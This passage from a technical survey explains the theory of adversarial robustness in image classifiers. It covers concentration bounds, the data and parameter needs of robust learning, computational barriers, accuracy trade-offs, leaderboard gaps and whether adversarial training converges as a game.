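Gilmer and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits, which, unlike the points on a sphere, vary much more in some directions than in others. If a cloud of points has a standard deviation of 10 in one direction, a classifier's 1% of errors can all lie at the far end of that direction. A typical point is then about 23 away from them, instead of the 2.33 it would be with a standard deviation of 1. For the digits, they found a region that contained 1% of the images and was at an average ℓ2 distance of 6.59 from the images. For an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance to an error was only 1.3.

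Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, made the search systematic. For ℓ∞ budgets, they grouped the most densely packed training images into clusters, drew a box around each cluster and treated everything outside the boxes as errors. They then enlarged the error region by the budget and counted how many test images it covered. This gives the error under attack of an imaginary classifier that is wrong only in that region. For ℓ2 budgets, they built the error region from balls instead. They compared the results with the best robust networks of the time:

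| Test | Network: clean error → error under attack | Best region found: clean error → error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.3 | 1.20% → 10.70% | 1.35% → 8.28% |
| MNIST, ℓ2 1.5 | 1.00% → 20.00% | 1.08% → 2.12% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 12.70% → 52.96% | 14.22% → 29.21% |

The first and last networks are from Mądry and colleagues. Their digit network was already close to the best region under the ℓ∞ budget. Their CIFAR-10 network was about 24 points worse than the best region, so concentration could not explain most of its failures.

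Much of that gap has since closed. With a lower starting error, the best CIFAR-10 region had an error of 5.94%, which rose to 18.13% under attack. The leading network today has a similar clean error of 6.32%, but its error under attack is 26.29%, about eight points higher than the region's.

The search shows that a region this robust exists, and a better search could find a more robust one, so the 18.13% does not limit robust accuracy to about 82%. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) continues the search with regions that have a single flat edge, the best shape in the Gaussian case. The boxes also fitted the training images better than the test images (13.69% against 18.13%), which suggests that the number of photographs limited the search. However, nobody knows how to train a classifier whose errors fall only in a chosen region.

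Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues also define a successful attack differently from the leaderboard. They count an attack only if the model's answer is wrong for the altered image, while on the leaderboard any answer that differs from the original label counts. The two definitions are equivalent if small changes never alter an image's true class, but small changes apparently do alter it for some CIFAR-10 images.

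Fawzi and colleagues compared their bound with real networks, using a generator with 100 inputs to model CIFAR-10 images. The bound implies that, for a quarter of the images, a change of at most 10% of the image's length as a vector alters the label. For an adversarially trained network, the corresponding figure was 0.2%, or 0.83% if the altered image also had to come from the generator. Both figures are less than a tenth of the theorem's upper limit.

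### Why larger images are still easier to attack

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that networks were much less robust at higher resolutions, which one might not expect if concentration doesn't apply to photographs. They shrank the same pictures to four sizes, trained 192 networks with various designs and defences, and measured the mean squared change per value needed to fool a network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. From 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels, the change needed to fool the most robust network at each size fell by a factor of about 6 for food, 15 for seeds and more than 20 for the AI-generated scenes.

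The larger pictures have 39 times as many values. If the images were concentrated like the Gaussian points, the total ℓ2 change would stay the same and the change per value would fall by a factor of 39. If they behaved like the enlarged digits, the change per value would not fall at all. The results are between these two cases. They describe networks that people know how to train, not the best possible classifier, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the images or the networks.

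Networks may have some of this weakness before training starts. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) proves that convolutional ReLU networks with random weights have adversarial examples at any fixed depth and any width. The proof applies an isoperimetric inequality to the set of all rotations in high-dimensional space, instead of to a distribution of images. The theorem doesn't cover trained networks, because training changes the weights.

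An argument based on errors in noisy images does apply to trained networks. It needs no assumption about photographs, because the added noise can be made exactly Gaussian. Suppose noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is added to every value of a CIFAR-10 image, and a network misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies. At least half of the copies must then lie within 0.23 of an error, while the noise itself has a length of about 5.5. For these copies, an attacker can cause an error with a change about 24 times smaller than the noise. The guarantee covers the noisy copies, not the clean photograph, and it weakens as the network makes fewer errors in noise.

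## What robustness costs in data, parameters and clean accuracy

Even if a robust classifier for photographs exists, finding it may require more training images than anyone has, more weights than is practical, or a longer search than any computer could finish. The classifier may also get more clean images wrong than an ordinary network does. Theorists have proved that versions of all four problems arise, mostly in artificial tasks, and the leaderboard gives a rough measure of the loss in clean accuracy.

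### Why robust learning needs more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied an artificial task with two classes and d input values. The class centres are negatives of each other, so in the simplest case a value that is +1 at one centre is −1 at the other. Each example is its class centre plus Gaussian noise on every value. They proved that one labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% error if the standard deviation σ of the noise is below some constant times d^(1/4).

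The classifier uses that one example as its weights, with the signs flipped if it came from the negative class. Suppose there are 3,072 values and σ is 4.8. Each weight is then a signal of size 1 plus noise almost five times as large. When the classifier scores a new input, the noise mostly cancels over the 3,072 values while the signal adds up, so the error rate is about 1%.

An attacker lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, where the noise doesn't cancel. With ε = 0.25, this classifier is right about half the time, no better than guessing. A classifier that used the true centres as its weights would make almost no errors under the same attack. So a robust classifier exists, but one example is too little data to find it. Averaging n examples divides the noise in the weights by √n, and five examples bring robust accuracy above 99%.

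Five examples is still very few, but the number needed grows with the size of the input. For an input of 150,528 values, with enough noise to again leave a 1% error after one example, the averaging method needs 14 examples. Schmidt and colleagues proved that for large d it needs about ε²√d examples, up to a constant factor. They also proved that with fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, every learning algorithm, whatever its network or training method, has an expected robust accuracy barely above 50%.

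How many extra examples robustness requires depends on the kind of data. In a second model, every input value is +1 or −1, and linear classifiers again need many more examples to become robust. But a classifier that first rounds each value to the nearer of the two removes the attacker's changes, so one example is again enough. Most pixels in handwritten digits are nearly black or nearly white, and adding a similar rounding step to an ordinary digit classifier gave close to the best robustness of the time at a budget of 0.1. Pixels in colour photographs take many values in between, so rounding doesn't help there. When Schmidt and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with PGD, its robust accuracy was 47% on test images, about 50 points lower than on training images.

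### Unlabelled images can fill the gap

Robustness mostly requires that a classifier's answer stays the same near each natural image, and nobody needs to know the right answer to check that. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, turned this observation into a theorem about the Gaussian model. Their method, self-training, has two stages:

1. Train a classifier on the few labelled examples. It is accurate but not robust.
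2. Use it to label a large number of unlabelled examples, and average those to get the final weights.

Many of the machine-made labels are wrong, but this does little harm. If 70% are right, the wrong ones cancel part of the signal, and the average contains 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 times the true centre. A linear classifier's answers depend only on the direction of its weights, so the shrinkage doesn't matter, and the noise still averages out. Carmon and colleagues proved that self-training needs no more labels than ordinary learning. It needs more examples in total than full labelling would, but only by a constant factor, though that factor is 72 in their proof.

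Irrelevant images are a bigger problem. If only one in ten unlabelled examples belongs to either class, the method needs ten times as many relevant examples, and so a hundred times as many unlabelled examples in total.

The experiments support the theory. Carmon and colleagues added 531,000 extra images, with their labels removed, to the 73,000 labelled images from SVHN, the set of house numbers. Robust accuracy rose by 4 to 10 points, and restoring the true labels added at most one more point. When they used the extra photographs behind their CIFAR-10 record for ordinary training, clean accuracy was 96.4% and robust accuracy was zero, so the photographs improve robustness only if developers also attack them during training.

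### The law of robustness

A second theorem concerns network size. A model with n parameters can usually fit n training examples, but *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) proves that fitting them smoothly takes about n · d parameters, where d is the number of input values. Smoothness here means a small Lipschitz constant, so that the function is nowhere steep.

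Suppose the labels lie between −1 and 1 and contain some noise, with variance σ², that no function of the input can predict. If a model with p parameters has an average squared training error of σ² − g, then, ignoring constants and logarithms,

L ≥ (g/σ) · √(nd/p)

The theorem assumes that the data come from a distribution that is concentrated in the sense of the last section, or from a mixture of a few such distributions. It also assumes that the parameters aren't extremely large and that a small change in them changes the function only slightly.

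The proof is a counting argument. Suppose the labels are coin flips and one smooth function is chosen before they are seen. On concentrated data, a smooth function has nearly the same value almost everywhere, so it can't be close to +1 on many inputs and close to −1 on many others. The chance that it gives the rarer answer on any one input is at most about e^(−d/L²). About half of the n examples need that answer, so the chance of matching all the labels is roughly e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent only about e^p meaningfully different functions. If p is much smaller than nd/L², probably none of them fits the labels.

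CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images (n) with 3,072 values each (d), so n · d is about 154 million. A model with a quarter as many parameters would have to be at least twice as steep somewhere. The required number of parameters can't be much higher than n · d, because a model that stores all the training images and puts a smooth bump around each one fits the labels with n(d + 1) parameters. Compressing a large robust network into a small one doesn't avoid the law unless the large network is exponentially large.

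The leading CIFAR-10 network has 366 million weights, more than 154 million, but this is partly a coincidence. It trained on 500 million images, for which n · d would be about 1.5 trillion. The law still allows such a network, because it applies only to models whose training error is below the noise level in the labels, and a network that trains on almost every image only once is unlikely to reach that level. Bubeck and Sellke point out that early stopping can also avoid the law.

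Photographs also vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count suggests, so Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law holds with a smaller, effective dimension in place of d. They put this dimension between 15 and 150 for handwritten digits, so the law would require about 1 million to 10 million parameters. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy on digits jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. The prediction fits these results only roughly, but much better than the old rule of one parameter per example, which gives 60,000.

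Bubeck and Sellke estimate that a robust ImageNet network needs 10 billion to 100 billion parameters, and suggest that none might exist yet because nobody has trained one that large. The largest AdvXL network has only about a billion. The estimate assumes an effective dimension of about a hundredth of the pixel count, or roughly 2,000. One measurement they cite is about 40, which would lower the requirement to about 560 million parameters, fewer than AdvXL already has. They prefer a larger figure because data packed into a small region behave as if they had more dimensions, but they call the whole discussion "highly speculative". I wouldn't use the estimate to decide how large a network to train.

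Even the factor of d depends on the assumption about the data. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) finds that, for general distributions, a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough. A version of the law for arbitrary data requires only that L be at least of order n^(1/d). For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is 1.004, so this version barely restricts the network.

### Fitting smoothly is not the same as test robustness

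The law only gives a lower bound on size, so a network with 154 million parameters isn't necessarily robust, and ordinary networks of that size aren't. The law also concerns training error and the network's steepest slope anywhere, measured in ℓ2, whereas the leaderboard measures accuracy on new photographs under ℓ∞ attacks. These can differ partly because a network can be very steep at inputs that no attacker can reach from a photograph.

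Bubeck and Sellke called the relationship with robustness on new data a "fantastic open problem". More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, took it up in a paper from February 2026, and their first result is easy to derive. Let ρ be the distance an attacker may move an input. On each training example, the attack can increase the model's error by at most L · ρ, so

robust training loss ≤ (√(training loss) + Lρ)²

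On new data, no model can have an average loss below the noise level σ², with or without an attack. The gap between robust test loss and robust training loss is therefore at least

σ² − (√(training loss) + Lρ)²

Suppose the noise level is 0.25, the training loss is 0.09, L is 1 and ρ is 0.1. The robust training loss is then at most 0.4² = 0.16, while the robust test loss is at least 0.25, so the gap is at least 0.09. Lowering L to 0.5, which makes the function smoother, raises the guaranteed gap to about 0.13. The gap grows because the smoother function looks better on the training data, where it is now robust around labels that were partly noise, and not because it is worse on new data.

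A model that satisfies the law's conditions as well as possible, with a close fit and a small L, can therefore still do much worse under attack on new data than its training results suggest. For steeper models, the guaranteed gap falls to zero, so the formula gives no information. More and colleagues also bound L through the complexity of the set of possible loss functions. They recover the weak n^(1/d) bound for the whole set, and a bound that also depends on the size of the attack for functions with a small loss. None of these results gives a network size that guarantees a particular robust accuracy.

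### Robust classifiers that exist but are hard to find

Enough data and a large enough network don't help if no algorithm can find the right weights in time. In *Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints*, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2019) listed four possible reasons why every known classifier was vulnerable. There might be no robust classifier, identifying one might take too much data or too much computation, or researchers might not have found the right algorithm yet.

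They argued that a shortage of data does not explain why robustness is hard to achieve. Suppose a developer has a finite list of candidate classifiers and knows that one of them is robust. Testing the candidates on a few attacked examples rules out most of the bad ones, so the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. The Gaussian task with 3,072 values has about 2^3,072 possible pairs of centres, and a modest multiple of 3,072 examples is enough to choose among them. However, testing every pair would take longer than the age of the universe.

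They proved that, for some tasks, every algorithm that uses the data only through averages is about that slow. This very broad family includes gradient descent, which uses the average gradient over the training set. In the hard task, the information that survives an attack lies in a few hidden directions. The two classes match in so many of their averages along these directions that telling them apart takes exponentially many queries. A simple linear classifier still learns the task easily when there is no attack.

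This leaves open whether some other kind of algorithm would succeed. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) gives a second construction that rules out all fast algorithms, but only under an assumption from cryptography. One class consists of random strings of zeros and ones. Strings in the other class start with a random seed, followed by bits that a generator computes from it. The generator uses a number N, the product of two large secret primes. It turns the seed into the remainder of a square number after division by N, repeatedly takes square roots starting from that remainder, and outputs whether each root is odd or even.

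Someone who knows the two primes can calculate the roots quickly, recompute the bits from the seed and compare. This classifier is also robust, because rounding each value to 0 or 1 restores the original string if an attacker changes every value by less than a half. Without the primes, no fast algorithm can tell the two classes apart. The construction then adds one input value that gives the label away but is so small that an attacker can reverse it. This makes ordinary learning trivial, but no fast algorithm can learn to do better than chance under attack, even though a fast robust classifier exists. The data contain enough information to find that classifier, since a computer with unlimited time could try every pair of primes and keep the one that fits.

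The assumption, called quadratic residuosity, is that no fast algorithm can tell which numbers are remainders of squares divided by N without knowing N's factors. (A simple test rules out half the numbers, so the assumption concerns the other half.) For N = 21, the number 4 is such a remainder, because 2² = 4. The number 5 is not, which is easy to see if you know the factor 3, because a square leaves 0 or 1 when divided by 3, and 5 leaves 2.

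Anyone who could factor N quickly could answer these questions, so the assumption is at least as fragile as RSA encryption, which also depends on factoring being hard. In November 2026, rumours spread that an AI model had broken RSA. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) and *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (Ferreira, 3 December 2026) both report that the rumours were false. The discovery, by the AI company Anthropic, was a quantum algorithm for lattice problems, which are the basis of some newer encryption systems. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, had heard many rumours of more immediate dangers to encryption but had no specific information about any.

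The quadratic residuosity assumption therefore still seems to hold. The evidence is indirect, because these reports are about RSA and someone could in principle break the assumption without factoring N. The evidence also covers only ordinary computers. A large quantum computer could factor N with Shor's algorithm, so the construction would not be hard for a learner that had one. The result about algorithms that use averages needs no cryptographic assumption, so it isn't affected.

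Neither task resembles image recognition. In *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019) argue that the connection also runs from robustness to cryptography: either developers can quickly learn an efficient robust classifier, or cryptographers can build new tools from the difficulty of doing so. Nobody has shown that the difficulty with photographs is computational. When Bubeck and colleagues wrote in 2019, the best CIFAR-10 defence they knew of had a robust accuracy below 50%. The record has since risen to about 75% with better data, larger networks and essentially the same training algorithm, so at least that part of the failure was not due to a computational barrier.

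### When accuracy and robustness conflict

Robustness also reduces clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* credits *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) with showing that this trade-off is inherent. In the paper's example, the label y is either +1 or −1. The first input value equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each of the other 3,072 values is drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0.05y and standard deviation 1, so any one of them alone barely helps predict y.

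Together, though, the weak values predict the label better than the strong one. A classifier that adds them up is right 99.7% of the time, because the sum has an average of 154y and a standard deviation of only 55. An attacker with ε = 0.1 can move every weak value by 0.1 against the label, which changes its average from 0.05y to −0.05y and leaves the same classifier right only 0.3% of the time. A classifier that looks only at the strong value is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, since moving +1 to 0.9 doesn't change its sign.

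No classifier can have both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy on this task. Suppose a classifier has 99% clean accuracy. The strong value is misleading in 5% of cases, and the classifier can be wrong in at most a fifth of these because its total error is 1%. If an attacker reverses the weak values of an example with y = +1 and a correct strong value, the result looks exactly like an example with y = −1 and a misleading strong value. The classifier predicts −1 for such examples at least four times in five, so its robust accuracy is at most 95% × 1/5 = 19%. This limit holds however the classifier is trained, so more data or computation wouldn't help.

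Yang and colleagues argue that the trade-off isn't inherent for photographs, since the classes in CIFAR-10 are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. Their argument is reasonable, but the distances alone don't prove it. In a sample of 50,000 examples from the artificial task, even the closest pair with different labels would typically differ by more than 3 in at least one value, whereas an attacker could make two examples identical only if they differed by at most 0.2 in every value. The sample would easily pass the separation test, but the 19% limit would still apply to new examples.

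Training results are better evidence for their view. Carmon and colleagues' network beat TRADES on both clean and robust accuracy. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) reports the same pattern in a regression problem, where robust training on extra inputs labelled by an ordinary model reduced error both with and without an attack. If the trade-off in these cases had come entirely from the task, unlabelled data could not have improved both measures. A smaller conflict may remain even when data are plentiful, and no experiment so far can exclude it.

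### The gap on the leaderboard

*VanillaBench*, by Niklas Bunzel, measures how much clean accuracy robust networks actually give up. It compares all 186 robust networks in four RobustBench rankings with ordinary ones, both the best available and, where a published score exists, one of exactly the same design. The gaps, in percentage points, are averages:

| Test | Robust networks | Their clean accuracy | Gap to the best ordinary network | Gap to the same design (number compared) |
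|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 12.01 | 7.92 (41) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 7.71 | 4.04 (9) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 29.47 | 13.96 (10) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 17.88 | 8.52 (30) |

(These figures come from the paper's tables. A figure caption puts the highest clean accuracy of any robust CIFAR-10 network at 64%, which the tables contradict.)

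The comparison with the best ordinary network overstates the accuracy lost to robustness, because that network usually also has a better design. Comparing robust and ordinary networks of the same design removes about a third of the gap on the main CIFAR-10 test and about half on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The remaining ImageNet gap of 8.52 points may be too low, because the ordinary scores come from the original training recipes rather than later, improved ones. The table's last column leaves out 94 networks for which Bunzel could find only a score for a related design.

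The averages also mix old and new networks with quite different aims. The largest loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 54.77 points, for a network with 44.73% clean accuracy, which is also the clean accuracy of the 2020 network whose robustness is almost fully certified. The smallest loss is 4.27 points, for MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one. The robust CIFAR-10 networks from 2020 averaged 84.56% clean accuracy, and those from 2023 averaged 93.16%.

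The best recent robust networks on CIFAR-10 now lose little clean accuracy. The top-ranked network scores 93.68% on clean images, about one point below the ordinary network on RobustBench. The transformer of Wu and colleagues scores 95.76%, a point above that ordinary network but almost four points below the best ordinary score of 99.50%. The gap is much larger on harder datasets. The ten most robust networks on CIFAR-100 average 74.87% on clean images, 21 points below the best ordinary network, and the corresponding gap on ImageNet is 13 points.

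## Whether attack and training converge as a game

Researchers analyse adversarial training as a game between an attacker and a defender because the best attacks change whenever the network's weights do. They want to know whether the two ever reach a state where neither can do better by changing its strategy alone, and how robust the network would then be.

### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each secretly choose heads or tails. The first player wins a pound from the second if the coins match and loses a pound if they differ. The game is zero-sum because one player's gain always equals the other's loss. A best response is the choice that does best against what the other player is doing, and a Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices that are best responses to each other.

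No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium here. If the coins match, the second player wants to switch, and if they differ, the first player does. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random, with heads and tails equally likely. If the second player showed heads 60% of the time, the first could always show heads and win 20p a round on average.

Let y be the first player's probability of heads minus the probability of tails, and let x be the same difference for the second player. The first player's average winnings are then f(x, y) = xy, and the equilibrium is x = y = 0. Suppose both players improve by gradient steps of 0.1, each using the other's previous value:

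x ← x − 0.1y

y ← y + 0.1x

Starting from x = 0.5 and y = 0, the players move to (0.5, 0.05), then to (0.495, 0.1), and keep circling the equilibrium. Each step multiplies x² + y² by 1 + 0.1² = 1.01, so the distance from the equilibrium grows by about 0.5% a step. After 100 steps it has grown by 64%, from 0.5 to 0.82. With a smaller step size, the distance grows more slowly but still grows. If the players take turns, so that one always responds to the other's latest move, they circle indefinitely at roughly the same distance.

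Cevher's *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game* lists several better algorithms for this game. In the extra-gradient method, each player works out where an ordinary step would lead, then steps from its original position using the gradients at that new point. The distance now shrinks by about 0.5% a step, or 39% over 100 steps. But Cevher also cites a 2020 result by Daskalakis and colleagues that, for min-max problems in general, even deciding whether an approximate solution exists is NP-hard. Common algorithms can also settle into regions that contain no solution. These are worst-case results, so they don't show that training on photographs must fail.

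Adversarial training also has an advantage over a game in which both players take equal steps, because the attacker typically takes about ten steps on each image before the defender updates the weights once. Suppose the defender chooses x and the attacker always chooses the best y, which is 1 when x is positive and −1 when x is negative. The defender's loss is then |x|. If the defender starts at x = 0.5 and takes steps of 0.1, x reaches the equilibrium at 0 and then stays within 0.1 of it.

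### What Danskin's theorem guarantees

The usual justification for treating the attacked image as fixed during a weight update is a theorem that John Danskin published in 1966. Write F(θ) for the highest loss that any permitted change δ can cause when the weights are θ. Under smoothness conditions, the theorem gives the slope of F when the weights move in a direction d:

slope of F along d = max over the worst attacks δ* of d · ∇_θ ℓ(θ, δ*)

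If there is only one worst attack, the gradient of F is the gradient of the loss at that attack, so treating the image as fixed is correct. Mądry and colleagues went further in a corollary, stating that the gradient at any worst attack, as long as it isn't zero, gives a direction that lowers F. Latorre, Krawczuk and Dadi (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training*, showed that this is false even with a smooth loss and a perfect attack.

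The coin game gives the simplest counterexample, from a lecture in Cevher's *Mathematics of Data* (2023). At x = 0, the loss xy is 0 for every y, so every attack is a worst-case attack. If the attacker picks y = 1, the gradient in x is 1, and any step against it raises |x|.

No direction could have helped there, because x = 0 is already the best point. But a step can also raise the robust loss when a better direction exists. Suppose a network has two weights, and two attacks on an image both cause a loss of 1. The gradients of their losses are (1, 2) and (1, −2). A step of 0.1 against the first gradient lowers the first attack's loss to 0.5 but raises the second's to 1.3, so the robust loss rises from 1 to 1.3. A smaller step would still raise it, but by less. A step of 0.1 against the average of the two gradients, (1, 0), lowers both losses to 0.9.

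Latorre and colleagues turned this into a training method, Danskin's Descent Direction. It runs several attacks on each image and, as *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains, looks for the combination of their gradients that gives the steepest descent. In networks with smooth neurons and no batch normalisation (which rescales a network's internal values), it raised robustness on CIFAR-10 faster than PGD early in training. PGD training still did better with ReLU neurons and batch normalisation, and they say that current theory can't explain why.

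The flaw is relevant to real networks because attacks from different starting points end in different places with similar losses, as Mądry and colleagues found with 100,000 restarts. The losses don't have to be exactly equal, since a weight update of ordinary size can make a slightly weaker attack stronger than the one used for training. Yet Cevher says in the lecture that the lack of descent doesn't seem to matter in practice.

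The example with two weights suggests a reason. After the first update, the second attack is the worst, so the next update moves against its gradient. That brings both losses to 0.8, just as two steps along the average would have. More generally, *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019) points out that if the loss is convex in the weights, the gradient at a worst attack is a subgradient. A small step against a subgradient can raise the loss, but it brings the weights closer to the best ones, so training with suitably shrinking steps still converges. The loss of a deep network isn't convex in its weights, so this explanation is plausible but unproven there.

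A weak attack can do more harm than a tie. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that an attack that falls short of the maximum loss can produce a zero gradient and stop training. In the coin game, if the attacker is stuck at y = 0, the defender's gradient is zero and x stays at 0.5, even though a better attack would cause a loss of 0.5.

Developers can measure how close an attack is to finished with a quantity known as the first-order stationary condition:

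ε · Σ|gᵢ| − Σ δᵢgᵢ

Here gᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the i-th input value at the attacked image, and δᵢ is the change made to that value so far. The result estimates how much the loss would still rise if every value moved to the end of its range in the direction of its gradient. With a budget of 8, a value that has moved by 8 in that direction adds nothing, while a value that has moved by 2 in that direction, with a gradient of 0.1, adds 0.6. A result of zero means that no small move would help the attack, but it doesn't show that the attack has found the true maximum. A defence that masks its gradients also produces a result near zero.

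### Convergence proofs for very wide networks

Gao, Cai and colleagues proved in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2019) that adversarial training converges if every layer of the network is wide enough. Their proof relies on the fact that an extremely wide network can fit the data with only small changes to its weights. For such small changes, the network's output is almost linear in the weights, so the loss is almost convex.

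The second fact comes from online learning, in which a learner chooses weights in each round and an opponent then chooses the loss. If the losses are convex, gradient descent guarantees that the learner's average loss is not much higher than that of the best fixed weights chosen with hindsight. This holds whatever the opponent does, so the attack can be any procedure. If some network near the starting point is robust, its loss is low against every attack, so the learner's average loss must become low. At least one network produced during training must therefore have a low loss.

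The required width is polynomial in the depth and the input dimension, but it grows as the 16th power of the depth and the 7th power of 1/τ, where τ is the permitted gap from the best possible loss. Ignoring constants, ten layers and a τ of 0.1 already require about 10²³ neurons per layer.

Gao and colleagues also had to show that a robust network exists near the starting point. For this step, they needed a width that grows exponentially with the number of input values. Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020), in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, removed the exponential for ReLU networks with two layers. (Yi Zhang, the first author, is not the Zhang behind TRADES.)

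They assume that the training images are well separated. When every image is rescaled to length 1, any two are at least s apart, and the attacker can move an image by up to ρ. The width must then be a fixed power of (n/τ)^(1/γ) times a power of the dimension, where n is the number of images, τ is now the target loss and γ = s(s − 2ρ).

The value of (n/τ)^(1/γ) depends heavily on the distance between the two closest inputs. For n = 50,000, τ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, inputs drawn at random are about 1.22 apart, and the value is about 14,000. If the two closest images are 0.2 apart, it rises to about 10²⁸⁵. Zhang and colleagues examined 500 CIFAR-10 photographs and found that probably only a very small share of the dataset has such close neighbours. Those images could be left out of training, but the network might then misclassify them.

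Both theorems guarantee a low loss only on the training images and against the attack used in training, and only for some network produced during training, not necessarily the last one. A network that has collapsed in one-step training can satisfy this guarantee, because its loss under FGSM is low even though PGD reduces its accuracy to zero. Gao and colleagues note that a stronger training attack makes the guarantee stronger.

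### Best responses that never settle

Outside these very wide networks, alternating between attack and training can fail even for a linear classifier. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) studied a task much like the one Tsipras and colleagues used to show a conflict between accuracy and robustness. The label y is +1 or −1. One input value equals the label 70% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each of the other values, of which there are about 2,000, has a mean of 0.01y and a standard deviation of 0.01. The attacker can change any value by 0.02.

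Each player makes a complete best response to the other's last move. For one of the weak values, the game proceeds as follows:

1. The classifier gives the value a positive weight, because its mean is 0.01 when the label is +1.
2. The attacker lowers it by 0.02, so the mean becomes −0.01.
3. The classifier trains on the attacked data until it fits them, which makes the weight negative.
4. The attacker now raises the value by 0.02, so the mean becomes 0.03.
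5. The classifier makes the weight positive again, and the cycle returns to line 2.

In the experiment, the weights kept fluctuating. The resulting classifier was right on 100% of clean inputs and 0% of attacked ones.

An equilibrium does exist, and Balcan and colleagues proved that every equilibrium has the same classifier. At equilibrium, the attacker lowers each weak value by 0.01 instead of 0.02 when the label is +1, and raises it by 0.01 when the label is −1. Their mean is then zero for both labels, so the classifier learns nothing from these values and gives them no weight. The attacker has no reason to change either, because moving a value with zero weight has no effect. This classifier is right 70% of the time, with or without an attack.

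Developers can find this classifier without playing the game. For a linear classifier, a formula gives the worst attack for any weights, so they can substitute that formula into the loss and minimise the result directly. In the same experiment, the classifier trained this way reached 70% on both clean and robust accuracy.

The two procedures also behaved differently on real images. Balcan and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, with an attack budget of 64/255 and five weight updates for each new attack. After ten rounds, alternating training reached about 20% robust accuracy and the direct method about 80%. With only one weight update per attack, the two did about equally well. Alternating training's robust accuracy was about 10 points lower with two updates than with one, and almost 20 points lower with three.

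Danskin's theorem explains this pattern. Right after an attack is computed, the gradient on the attacked images equals the gradient of the true robust loss, at least when the worst attack is unique. After one update the attack is out of date, and further updates fit the classifier to changes the attacker would no longer make. Standard PGD training mostly avoids the cycle because it recomputes the attack before every update. The result therefore applies more to training to completion on a fixed set of attacked images than to adversarial training as developers usually run it.

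### Classifiers chosen at random

Some versions of the game have no equilibrium with a fixed classifier. Suppose a defender has two classifiers for a photograph of a cat. The first fails if the attacker makes change A, the second fails if the attacker makes change B, and no available classifier withstands both. If the defender uses the first, the attacker chooses A. The defender then switches to the second, the attacker switches to B, and the cycle repeats, as in matching pennies.

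As in matching pennies, randomness restores the equilibrium. If the defender picks one of the two classifiers by a coin toss after the attacker has committed to a change, the attack succeeds half the time. Either classifier alone would fail every time against an attacker who knew which one was in use. A general theorem of game theory guarantees that a zero-sum game has such an equilibrium whenever both players have finitely many options and may randomise. In the adversarial game, the possible networks and images are not limited to a finite set. Meunier and colleagues studied randomised equilibria for this game in 2021.

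According to Balcan and colleagues, Pinot and colleagues proved in 2020 that the game has no equilibrium if both the classifier and the attacker are deterministic. Pinot and colleagues assume that the attacker is penalised for changing an image and so leaves it alone if the change wouldn't alter the classifier's answer. Because of this assumption, their result need not contradict the deterministic equilibrium in the linear task.

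That assumption would eliminate the equilibrium in the linear task. The attacker keeps shifting 2,000 values that the classifier ignores, and an attacker penalized for those changes would stop. These weak values would then predict the label again, the classifier would start using them, and the attacker would have a reason to shift them again. So the existence of an equilibrium can depend on a detail of the attacker's incentives that doesn't affect the robust accuracy of any given classifier.

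### Attackers with a different goal

Another weakness of the standard game is the attacker's objective. Developers care about wrong answers, but the attack in PGD training tries to maximise the cross-entropy loss. This substitution is safe for the defender, because cross-entropy (suitably scaled) is never lower than the error count, so a low loss guarantees few errors. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, point out that the argument doesn't work for the attacker, because raising an upper bound on the error doesn't guarantee any errors.

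An example from Cevher's lecture has four classes: dog, cat, frog and clown. The right answer is "dog", and the attacker can choose between two changes:

| | Dog | Cat | Frog | Clown | Cross-entropy | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First change | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | Cat |
| Second change | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.35 | Dog |

An attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks the second change, and the network still answers "dog". The first change would have fooled it.

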